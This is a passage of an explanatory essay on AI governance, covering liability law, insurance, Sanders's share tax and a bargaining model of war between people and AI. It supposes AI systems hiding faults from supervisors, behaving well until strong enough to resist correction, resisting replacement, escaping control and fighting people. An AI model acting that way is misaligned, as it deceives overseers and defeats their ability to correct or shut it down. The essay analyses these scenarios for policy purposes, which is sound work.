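Under liability law, a court sets the payment after the harm, but a company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful beforehand. If a release has a 2 per cent chance of doing $1 billion of damage, the company's expected liability is $20 million. A tax of $20 million would have the same effect, but an official would first have to know the probability of damage. Weil (2025) counts this as an advantage of liability in *The case for AI liability*, since people who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree on who should pay for the damage.

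Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the best-known proposal of this kind for advanced AI. The Oregon Law Review is due to publish the latest version of the proposal, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, in 2027. According to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's announcement of a talk by Weil, the framework combines strict liability, punitive damages for uninsurable risks, and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

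### Paying without proof of fault

In most American injury cases, the victim has to prove negligence, or that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays no matter how careful it was. Weil gives two examples in *Your AI Breaks It?*: rubble from a neighbour's dynamite hits someone, and a neighbour's pet tiger bites off someone's hand. Courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when people take care.

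Suppose a developer runs every safety test known to its industry, and its model still destroys a hospital's records. The hospital would probably lose a negligence case, but under strict liability the developer would pay. Courts deciding negligence usually ask whether the company left out some reasonable precaution, and rarely ask whether it should have built the model at all. Strict liability gives the company a reason to delay or cancel a release, because it must pay even for accidents that no precaution could prevent.

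It is uncertain whether courts would treat AI as abnormally dangerous, as they do dynamite. Weil argues that training frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power, but expects disagreement about whether a highly significant risk remains when developers take reasonable care. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues for strict liability on the ground that even AI's creators admit they do not know what it can do. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would treat uncontrollable general-purpose AI as abnormally dangerous unless its developer could show it was safe.

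In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan makes the main case for keeping negligence, which is that strict liability can deter releases that would benefit society overall. Suppose a model earns its developer 5, brings other people benefits worth 7 and does expected harm of 8. Society gains 4 from the release, but under strict liability the developer loses 3, so it does not release the model. A court applying negligence can take the benefits to others into account. To help victims who cannot prove carelessness, Ramakrishnan would let a jury hear the case whenever a model behaves in a way that closely resembles a serious human wrong.

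### A company can lose only what it owns

Strict liability works less well as the possible damage grows. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion creates a 1 per cent chance of $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than the $1 trillion it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. A safety measure that cost $20 billion and halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $50 billion. The company would not adopt it, because its own expected loss would fall by only $5 billion.

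Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay, and Kovac (2021) warned that this problem could undermine liability law for AI that develops in ways its designers did not intend. The figure of $10 trillion is plausible. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so it equals the value of a million deaths, which is the scale Weil uses to explain an uninsurable risk in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Once the damage is enough to bankrupt a company, additional damage costs it nothing, so it has no financial reason to prefer a disaster that kills a million people to one that kills a billion. If the disaster killed everyone, no courts or victims would remain to order or receive payment.

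### Charging for a disaster in a smaller case

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes collecting damages earlier, in "near misses" where the company can still pay. Suppose an AI system that manages a business's computers hides a fault from its supervisors to finish a task, and the fault does $100 million of damage. The business survives, but the incident suggests that the developer was willing to release systems that deceive people, and a more capable system of the same kind might do far worse.

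A court would first award the business $100 million in compensation. It would then add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe that the developer took at the same time. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless defendants, so Weil would have to widen their use. A simple version of the calculation is:

punitive damages = unpaid expected harm ÷ chance of the smaller incident × overlap

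In the example of the $1 trillion company, $90 billion of the $100 billion in expected harm would go unpaid. If the smaller incident had a 30 per cent chance of happening, punitive damages would be $300 billion, so the company would expect to pay $90 billion.

The overlap is how much the precautions that would have prevented the smaller incident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. If they would have reduced both risks equally, the overlap is 1. If the incident was a chatbot's mistake about a refund, the overlap is close to zero and so are the punitive damages.

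With full overlap, the company has the right incentive. The safety measure that halves both risks now saves it $45 billion in expected punitive damages, in addition to the earlier $5 billion. The total saving of $50 billion equals the measure's value to society and exceeds its $20 billion cost, so the company adopts it. The table shows how much this result depends on the chance of a smaller incident.

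| Chance of a smaller incident | Punitive damages needed | Can a $1 trillion company pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $180 billion | Yes |
| 30% | $300 billion | Yes |
| 9% | $1 trillion | Only with everything it owns |
| 1% | $9 trillion | No |

The proposal therefore works only if near misses are much more likely than the catastrophe, at least nine times as likely in this example. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, the same figure that officials could not find when they tried to set a corrective tax. A court would at least have an actual incident to examine. But Weil's point that liability does not require agreement on the size of the risk holds for compensation and not for punitive damages.

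The US constitution is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation are likely to satisfy the right to due process. In the example, the punitive damages are 3,000 times the compensation. If a court limited them to nine times, they would be $900 million, or 0.3 per cent of the amount needed. A legislature could authorise larger awards, but judges could still strike them down.

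### When there are few warnings

A developer might respond by preventing the small incidents and leaving the large risk alone. If it trained its model to avoid only the kinds of deception that lead to lawsuits, the chance of a near miss might fall from 30 to 15 per cent while the danger of catastrophe stayed the same. If the court still used the 30 per cent figure to calculate the award, the developer would save $45 billion in expected damages with almost no gain in safety. A court that knew the new figure could double the award to $600 billion, but if the chance fell below 9 per cent, the award would have to exceed what the company owns. Weil accepts that developers may do this, and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. This limit stops courts from awarding punitive damages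 for irrelevant incidents, but it does not help when the relevant ones never occur.

A misaligned system with enough foresight might cause no small incidents. If it expected people to correct it after the first sign of trouble, it would do better to behave well until it was strong enough to resist. Strategic conflict might therefore begin without any earlier incident for a court to punish. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability works badly for uninsurable risks when warnings are unlikely. Elsewhere, he doubts whether any politically viable policy would do much about such risks.

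The same post describes another harm that liability does not cover. A laboratory that moves ahead may lead its competitors to hurry and take less care. If a competitor's model then causes a disaster, the first laboratory owes nothing, and Weil thinks it would be neither fair nor practical to make it pay.

### What an insurer would have to measure

Compulsory insurance requires a company to arrange money for possible damages before it takes the risk. Suppose a law makes a developer buy $50 billion of cover before it releases a model, and the insurer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of paying the full amount. The premium would be at least $500 million. If better safeguards halved that chance, the developer would save $250 million before any lawsuit. A start-up with few assets would have to pay a premium too. Insurance also replaces an optimistic developer's estimate of the risk with that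 of an insurer, which loses money if its estimate is too low.

Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the cost of their risks unless they are liable for the damage, because otherwise they have little to insure. Some states, including California, also forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, so a law based on Weil's framework would have to change that rule.

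To set a fair premium, an insurer needs to know how often a model will fail, how much damage each failure will do and how far each safeguard reduces it. Car insurers learn this from millions of accidents, but AI insurers have few claims to learn from and often rely on simulations that test how likely a model is to make errors. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* describes this testing as a de facto audit. Experience from cyber insurance may not help much. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports a finding by Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents.

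Insurers also have to know whether failures will happen together. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $10 million claim. If the failures are unrelated, about ten customers will claim in a normal year and hardly ever more than 25, so $250 million is enough to pay them. But if all 1,000 use the same AI model and it fails for everyone at once, the insurer has no claims in about 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. The average cost is $100 million a year in both cases, but the $10 billion bill would bankrupt the insurer.

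Even if insurers could set a premium, people might not gain from it. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could make the people it protects pay much more to insure against injury, and that this extra cost might exceed the benefit of greater safety. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would impose liability without fault only where someone can insure the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions.

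### The nuclear precedent

American law already requires insurance for nuclear power, another technology that could cause a catastrophe. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a nuclear power plant must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to a fixed amount each, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

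Henson proposes a similar umbrella for AI. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) also uses the nuclear precedent to argue for more liability for developers, but only for catastrophes that are still insurable. A shared pool gives each operator a financial reason to care how safely the others work, because it would have to help pay for an accident at a competitor's plant. Five AI developers could fund a $16 billion pool if each promised about $3 billion, which the largest could afford.

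A $16 billion pool would pay for only 0.16 per cent of a $10 trillion disaster, and capping liability at that amount would also weaken the incentive to prevent one. Without a cap, a 1 per cent chance of disaster would cost the $1 trillion company $10 billion on average. With the cap, the same chance would cost the whole industry only $160 million. American nuclear safety has never depended on insurance alone, because operators also need a licence and a regulator can shut down their plants.

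### Lawmakers extend liability while insurers withdraw

American courts are hearing the first major group of injury suits over general-purpose AI models, including several about suicides that families blame on chatbots. Hilbert (2026) finds in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that some courts have begun to hold AI companies accountable under existing product liability and agency law. Legislators have mostly tried to make such suits easier.

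- California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. According to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, victims must still prove that the system caused the harm and that the harm was foreseeable.
- The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI developers and let victims sue in federal court, as Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) explains.
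- A New Jersey bill would impose strict liability on chatbot providers. It had not passed either house by 10 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026).
- In the European Union, the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) adds that a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, covers software.

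Of these efforts, a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, is closest to Weil's approach. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, forbid contracts that shift the cost to someone else and give victims six years from the discovery of an injury to sue. At a hearing on 30 September, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, senators of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). All these measures would make it easier for victims to win their cases, but they would not increase what a bankrupt company could pay.

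Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI losses. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators to let them exclude AI claims from standard business policies, according to *The coverage gap*, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion immediately. In January 2026 the organisation that writes standard policy wording for American insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, as National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains. Many older policies still cover AI losses, according to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), but businesses may lose that cover when they renew.

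Some insurers sell AI policies, but only small ones. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, so a developer that needed $50 billion of cover would need a thousand such policies. Specialist insurers estimate the potential liabilities of the largest AI companies at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The head of the AI insurer Testudo told Hindustan Times that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

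A strict insurance requirement would therefore effectively ban the largest models, at least for now. Some industry officials want the US government to cover losses above a certain level. If the government did this for free, taxpayers would carry the risk and developers would have less reason to reduce it. If it charged a fair premium, it would have to estimate the risk of catastrophe, as it would to set a corrective tax.

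### Proof, delay and escape

Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness but must still prove causation. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third connect it to a bank, and nobody may be able to say why the model emptied an account. Hilbert would trace the decisions each company made, then divide the liability according to how specific its intentions were and how well it could foresee the harm. This could work where companies keep good records, but it would be much harder after an attack by copies of a model running on stolen computers, with no log of who started them.

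Courts are also slow. *Keep the Future Human* predicts that AI lawsuits will take years and end in fines that hardly matter to large companies, so it proposes making executives personally liable as well. A developer that expects the race for advanced AI to be decided within three years will give little weight to a judgment it might face in ten. Compulsory insurance handles this delay better because the developer must pay the premium before releasing the system.

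Ramakrishnan's more troubling objection is that liability may discourage developers from looking for dangers. A company that studies how its model might cause a catastrophe creates documents that a victim's lawyer can use against it. The punitive damages Weil proposes could make this worse, because the developer's own estimate of the risk would be the best evidence for a larger award. Society depends heavily on these companies to discover the risks, so Ramakrishnan concludes that government or independent experts must check their work before harm occurs. In an earlier Lawfare article, Ramakrishnan and two co-authors treated liability as useful but secondary to regulation. Weil replied that liability should be central because it deals directly with the main problem, which is that companies gain from risks that other people bear.

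Liability has the least effect when nobody controls the system. The developer still owes damages, and in California it cannot defend itself by arguing that the system acted autonomously, but the threat of damages could influence the developer only before the system escaped. Once the damage exceeds the company's assets, liability no longer gives it a financial reason to fulfill even its duty to help contain the system. A judgment would not deter the system itself. If the system causes damage abroad, victims may have to persuade a court in the developer's country to make the company pay. If a government built the system, they may not be able to sue at all.

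## A tax paid in company shares

Taxes and liability give a company's owners a reason to be careful, but the owners still make the decisions. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed making the public one of those owners through a one-time tax that the largest AI companies would pay in their own stock. A public body would vote the shares. In a press release from his Senate office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he says the American people "must have the ability to slow it down". Most taxes on AI could slow it only by making it more expensive, whereas a shareholder with enough votes could change what a company trains and releases.

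### What Sanders's bill would take

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would cover any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, which includes data centres, the chips and computers in them, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. A company that also has other businesses would have to split off its AI business within 90 days, and only the AI business would pay the tax.

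The company would pay with new shares. For example, if it had 100 shares, it would issue another 100 to a public fund, which would then own half the company. The existing owners would keep their 100 shares, but their stake would fall from all of the company to half.

The fund must receive half of each class of shares, which matters when founders hold shares with extra votes. Suppose a company has 90 million ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 million founders' shares with ten votes each. If it paid the tax with 100 million new ordinary shares, the fund would own half the shares but have only 34 per cent of the votes, instead of the 50 per cent it would have with half of each class.

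A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, subject to Senate approval, with no more than four from one party. Members could not own shares in AI companies or work for one for five years after leaving.

Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's value on direct payments, health care, education and housing. Sanders's office estimates the fund at $7 trillion, so 5 per cent would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for every American. The source of the cash is less clear. The bill does not require the commission to sell shares to make these payments, so the natural source is dividends. The fund would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI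 do not make a profit, as Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI*. If the commission raised the whole 5 per cent by selling shares, its stake would fall from 50 to about 30 per cent in ten years.

The tax continues after the first payment. Whenever a company issues shares to investors or staff, it has to give the fund the same number. Suppose a company sells shares to raise $10 billion for computing power. The fund gets half of the value the computing power adds to the company but pays for none of it, so the computing power has to add $20 billion before the other owners gain anything. This requirement could slow AI development more than the original payment would, because companies without profits depend on new investors. A company that can borrow the $10 billion avoids the problem.

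### Why shares, and whether it is legal

The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz worked out the idea in *Sharing the Algorithm* before Sanders took it up. A tax on profits collects nothing while a company is losing money, but a tax paid in shares already gives the public a claim on later profits. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also expect public owners to learn about problems directly and act earlier than a regulator could. They accept that the tax would delay AI, because investors would put in less money and public directors might pause some projects.

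In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), Polcz and Bearer-Friend write that the Sanders bill uses their framework. But the bill goes further than their article, in which they did not envisage the public holding a controlling stake.

Companies would probably challenge the tax in court, as the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) points out. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but not for taxes it collects. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that the measure is a tax because owners would keep their shares, although the shares would lose value. They also cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax paid in oyster shells.

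The main legal difficulty is that a payment in kind looks more like a tax if the goods are interchangeable, as money is. Shares in a large listed company come close, but shares in a private company have no market price. Unlike the oyster shells, the shares would also come with board seats. The courts may never have to decide the question, since the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

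### Voluntary alternatives

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give people a share in the growth of AI. According to the American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*, OpenAI might donate some of its stock to start the fund. President Trump and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, have since indicated that the administration is working on a voluntary scheme. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz predict that the government would get either non-voting shares or a contractual share of revenue, and they call the arrangement a bribe to stall regulation. They are defending a rival plan, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* also raises the possibility that Altman wants political goodwill or government contracts. The hedge fund Bridgewater proposes that the government buy shares with the revenue from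 the token tax Bridgewater recommends.

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, sets out an older, voluntary proposal in which a company promises in advance to give away part of any extreme profits. In the paper's illustrative schedule, a company gives away nothing until its annual profits reach 0.1 per cent of world output. It then gives away 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of anything above that. If world output is $100 trillion, a company with $1 trillion in profits gives away $9 billion, and one with $2 trillion gives away $209 billion.

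Companies might sign such a promise because it costs them almost nothing now, but for the same reason it hardly affects what they train today. By the time it costs a lot, a company may be rich and powerful enough to get out of it.

| Proposal | Compulsory? | What the public receives | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Yes | Half of the shares | Half |
| Bearer-Friend and Polcz's article | Yes | A smaller stake | A minority |
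| OpenAI's fund | No | Possibly donated shares | Not specified |
| Windfall clause | Only once signed | Part of extreme profits | None |

### What half the votes could do

Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, shareholders elect directors, who oversee the managers who run the company. The commission would therefore need to elect directors who were willing to stop a training run, because it couldn't stop one directly by a shareholder vote.

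Half the votes would often be enough to choose the board, because the candidates with the most votes normally win. If the commission casts 50 votes and the other owners cast only 40 of their 50, the commission's candidates win. If a founder controls the other half and uses every vote, the two sides tie and may have to share the board equally. The table assumes that each side has half the directors.

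| Decision | What the commission's side could do |
|---|---|
| Merge with another company or change the charter | Block it, because this needs more than half of all votes |
| Spend $15 billion on computing power | Block it, if the board has to approve the purchase |
| Stop a training run that managers have started | Nothing without one more director |
| Dismiss the chief executive | Nothing without one more director |

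When the board is tied, the managers continue what they are already doing. But half the directors could still use their power over spending as leverage. For example, they could refuse to approve new computing power until the managers agreed to get the full board's approval for every large training run and release.

Directors normally have to serve the company and its shareholders, so one who delayed a profitable model to protect outsiders might be sued. The bill protects the commission's directors from such lawsuits and requires them to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where this costs the owners money. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that a company which acts against its financial interests can hardly stay profitable, so the fund would fail. This overstates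 the problem, because a company can delay a product for six months and still make money. A bigger weakness is that the bill does not rank the five goals, so directors could approve a risky release to save jobs or keep the company solvent.

The bill could also weaken companies' existing safeguards. Anthropic has given an independent trust a special class of shares that can elect a majority of its directors. The fund would receive half of every class, so the trust could no longer elect those directors alone.

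The most important limit is on the fund's ability to slow a race between companies. A laboratory that pauses for safety may lose its lead to a competitor. The fund would not benefit from one American competitor beating another, because it would own half of each. If one company took $10 billion of value from another, the fund would gain $5 billion on the first and lose $5 billion on the second. It would therefore be well placed to slow them all down together, but the bill forbids the commission to vote its shares in a way that coordinates how rival companies compete. The commission might be able to demand similar safety tests, but a joint pause in training would probably be illegal. The rule is sensible, because an owner that could arrange a joint pause could also arrange higher prices. A regulator with the right powers could order the pause without owning any shares.

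The commission would also have no directors at a laboratory that sold less than $200 million of AI a year, and the United States could hardly force a Chinese developer to issue shares. Like a tax on training runs, the commission's votes could help only before a system escaped control.

### A government that profits from speed

Sanders's office promises that the public will be able to slow AI down and that the fund could pay for a decent standard of living if AI companies keep growing rapidly. These promises conflict whenever a safety measure reduces profits.

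At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, the government gets at most 21 cents of an extra dollar of profit. If it also owned half the shares, it would have a claim on half of the remaining 79 cents, for a total of about 60 cents. If a new safety law reduced the value of AI companies by 10 per cent, the fund would lose $700 billion and the annual payment would fall by about $100 a person. Voters would notice the smaller payment but not the catastrophe that the law had prevented.

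Even a small stake creates some of this pressure. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial incentive to help the company grow.

In principle, public ownership could make companies more careful, because the public suffers the harm as well as receiving the profit. Suppose a release would earn $5 billion and do $8 billion of expected harm to the public. Private owners who do not expect to pay for the harm will approve it. A public owner with a half stake would gain $2.5 billion and lose $8 billion, so it would refuse if it counted both. As with a corrective tax, someone would have to estimate the harm, and the commission would have to take a speculative loss as seriously as a certain payment. Independence might help the commission do this, but it would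 not remove the pressure on Congress, which writes the laws on AI and decides how to spend the fund's money.

Officials could also use the shares to reward friends and punish opponents. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that the government's current holdings lack the special inspector and congressional panel that oversaw its 2008 rescue fund. Sanders's bill is better in this respect because it would require the commission to publish its votes every quarter.

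Congress could reduce the conflict of interest by separating voting rights from profits. Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider letting lawmakers write the terms of a new kind of share. Such a share could give the government a veto over large training runs but no dividend. The government's shares would then earn it nothing from faster growth, but it would have to find the money for displaced workers elsewhere.

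### Governments that need their people less

A state that depends on AI profits for revenue might also give less attention to its citizens, as *Position* argued by comparison with oil states. Two works from 2025 develop this argument further.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, governments and companies have less reason to respect people's votes and choices. Each step, such as automating a tax office or replacing soldiers with drones, may seem sensible. Companies that grow rich from automation can use their money to influence the rules, which makes further automation easier.

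In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine name the underlying incentive after the "resource curse" of oil states. Suppose a government spends 10 on schools, and the better-educated workers later pay 12 more in tax. Even a selfish government would build the schools. If AI does most of the work and the extra tax falls to 4, only a government that cares about its people, or fears losing their votes, would build them.

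Governments can have other reasons to look after their citizens. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, because pensioners vote and younger people expect to grow old. But most people in these democracies still work, and nobody knows whether elections would protect citizens as well if the government needed almost none of them.

A public fund does not create this problem, because automation would shrink the tax revenue from wages anyway. Without a fund, more of the profits would go to private owners, who do not have to win elections. But the right to a payment gives people less bargaining power than a job, because recipients have nothing to withhold, as workers do when they strike. Sanders's bill does not guarantee the payment, since Congress would have to approve the spending. The bill cites Alaska's oil fund as a model, but the annual payment there fell from $3,284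 in 2022, when it included one-off help with energy costs, to $1,000 in 2025.

### What Norway's success depends on

Norway is the best counterexample to the resource curse. It has saved much of its oil revenue in a public fund, shares the benefits widely and remains a healthy democracy. Drago and Laine treat it as an exception and credit its strong institutions. Norway already had free elections and an honest civil service when it found oil in 1969.

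The spending rule for Norway's fund also helps, because the government aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund each year. Ordinary taxes therefore still pay for most public services, and the state still needs people who work. The fund invests abroad and, as critics of Sanders's plan note in TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, owns at most 10 per cent of any listed company, so Norwegian ministers have little to gain from relaxing a safety rule for one company.

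Sanders's fund would instead hold half of the American companies that its own government regulates. The commission could sell most of these shares and buy a wide range of foreign ones, as Norway does, but it would then give up the votes that were supposed to make AI safer.

The United States could copy Norway's spending rule, but not the conditions that make it work. Oil made Norway rich without replacing its teachers, soldiers or nurses, so the government still needed them. Norway's experience is good evidence that a democracy can manage a large public fund while most of its people work, but no country has yet tried to manage one when the state no longer needs its people's work.

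## Taxing AI systems that own property

In every scheme so far, the taxpayer has been a person or a company. An AI system cannot owe tax today because it cannot own anything, and the law treats it as the property of the company that made it. But corporations can already hold property and sign contracts without being human, and some philosophers and lawyers would extend these rights to advanced AI. A system that earned its own money could then pay tax on it. No tax office could bill an escaped system, but a system with these rights would have an account and something to lose. If the system were also strong enough to resist, the government would need to know how much tax it could charge before the system would rather fight than pay.

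### How much tax a strong AI system would accept

Goldstein analyzes this using the political scientist James Fearon's bargaining model of war. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could have more if they agreed on how to divide it instead. Each side compares its share under a deal with what it expects from a war, which is the value of the prize multiplied by its chance of winning, minus its losses from fighting.

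Suppose people and AI systems have resources worth 100 to divide. The AI systems would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting. (The numbers are invented, and in Goldstein's version war destroys a fraction of the resources.) War is then worth 20 to the AI systems and 60 to people. Each side will accept any deal that gives it at least as much as war would, so there can be peace if the AI share is between 20 and 40.

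A tax moves the AI share within this range or out of it. Suppose the AI systems start with 35.

| Tax | AI share after tax | People's share | Who would gain by fighting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 65 | Nobody |
| 10 | 25 | 75 | Nobody |
| 20 | 15 | 85 | The AI systems |

The highest safe tax here is 15. It depends only on how well the AI systems would do in a war, not on how much harm they do or how much money displaced workers need. If their chance of winning rose to 50 per cent, war would be worth 40 to them, more than their untaxed share of 35, and the government would have to pay them 5 to keep the peace.

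The example treats AI systems as one side, although there may be many of them. Copies of a single model with the same goals might act together without much organisation. Goldstein also describes how different systems could learn to cooperate, starting with strikes at the companies that use them, then setting up shared funds and their own police forces. They might eventually tax one another to pay for this protection.

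### Misjudged strength and missing limits

Some deal is always better for both sides than war, so Goldstein has to explain why wars happen. He thinks three causes are especially likely between people and AI: information failures, power shifts and missing focal points.

An information failure occurs when the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI systems put their chance at 60 per cent and people put it at 30, the AI systems will demand at least 50 and people will offer at most 40. With these war costs, no deal is possible once the two estimates are more than 20 percentage points apart.

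The two sides' estimates of who would win a war could easily be that far apart. An AI system's score on a multiple-choice test is little help in predicting whether it would win, and there has been no earlier war between people and AI to learn from. Biological weapons might not affect software. Both sides would also have a reason to bluff. Some people may refuse to believe that an AI system could be a serious opponent, and so see no need to offer it anything.

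A government could even start a war by mistake when a deal was available. Suppose the AI systems put their chance of winning at 45 per cent, so they need a share of at least 35 per cent to accept a deal. People still put that chance at 30 per cent and would give up as much as 40 per cent if they had to. But officials think the AI systems will settle for 20 per cent, so they set a tax that leaves the systems 25 per cent. Tax returns would not correct the error, because they show what a system earns, not what it could do in a war.

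Focal points are obvious stopping places that help enemies limit a war without negotiating. Armies have stopped at coastlines, avoided nuclear weapons and spared civilians, partly because each side could see that the other might do the same. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that holds back alone gets 0 while its opponent gets 0.3, so each will hold back only if it expects the other to.

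This expectation is harder to form when the opponent has no civilians or cities to leave unharmed and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war could have a front line. The lack of focal points mainly affects how destructive a war becomes, and a tax can do little to create them.

### A promise that nobody can enforce

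Power shifts are the hardest of the three causes to address with a tax. Goldstein expects AI systems to grow stronger, sometimes in sudden jumps, as developers use more data and computing power, and to grow faster still if AI helps improve AI. People may then prefer to fight early, while they are still likely to win. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for a similar reason.

Adding a second period to the example shows why a tax might not prevent this. There is another 100 to divide tomorrow, when the AI systems' chance of winning a war will have risen from 30 to 90 per cent. A war today would settle how the 100 is divided in both periods.

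If people fight today, they have a 70 per cent chance of winning 200, which is worth 140, or 130 after the cost of the war. If they keep the peace, they can take at most 100 today, by taxing at 100 per cent. Tomorrow the AI systems could get 80 by fighting, so people can keep only 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to people, so they do better to attack now.

The AI systems would get only 50 from this war, so they would much rather avoid it. They could let people have everything today and promise them 40 tomorrow. People would get 140 in all and the AI systems 60, so both would be better off than if they fought. But tomorrow the AI systems could get 80 by fighting, and no court could make them accept only 60. People know this today, so they have no reason to believe the promise.

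How far power shifts is therefore crucial. The table shows how much people would need today to make peace as good as war.

| AI's chance of winning tomorrow | Most that people can keep tomorrow | Least that people need today | Can a tax today keep the peace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80 | 50 | Yes |
| 50% | 60 | 70 | Yes |
| 80% | 30 | 100 | Only at 100 per cent |
| 90% | 20 | 110 | No |

Agreements about the off switch have the same problem. AI systems that accept an off switch give up most of their power to bargain over anything else, with no guarantee that people will treat them well afterwards. Giving AI systems a right to improve themselves would shift power toward them. Fearon has argued that rational opponents can often keep adjusting a bargain if power shifts gradually, which is why Goldstein considers sudden jumps in ability among the most dangerous shifts.

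### Trade in place of a promise

Goldstein's suggestions include more trade between people and AI, so that both would lose more from a war. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) develops this into a legal proposal to give advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Goldstein and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argue for these rights as a way to protect people, whether or not AI systems are conscious.

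Salib and Goldstein begin with the incentives under current law. If a system shares only 40 per cent of its owner's goals, the owner would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent. Like the coffee robot, the first system has a reason to resist being replaced, and the police and courts would take the owner's side. Salib and Goldstein simplify this to a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone.

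| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| People leave AI systems alone | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. If the AI systems attack, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI systems hold back, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI systems face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000.

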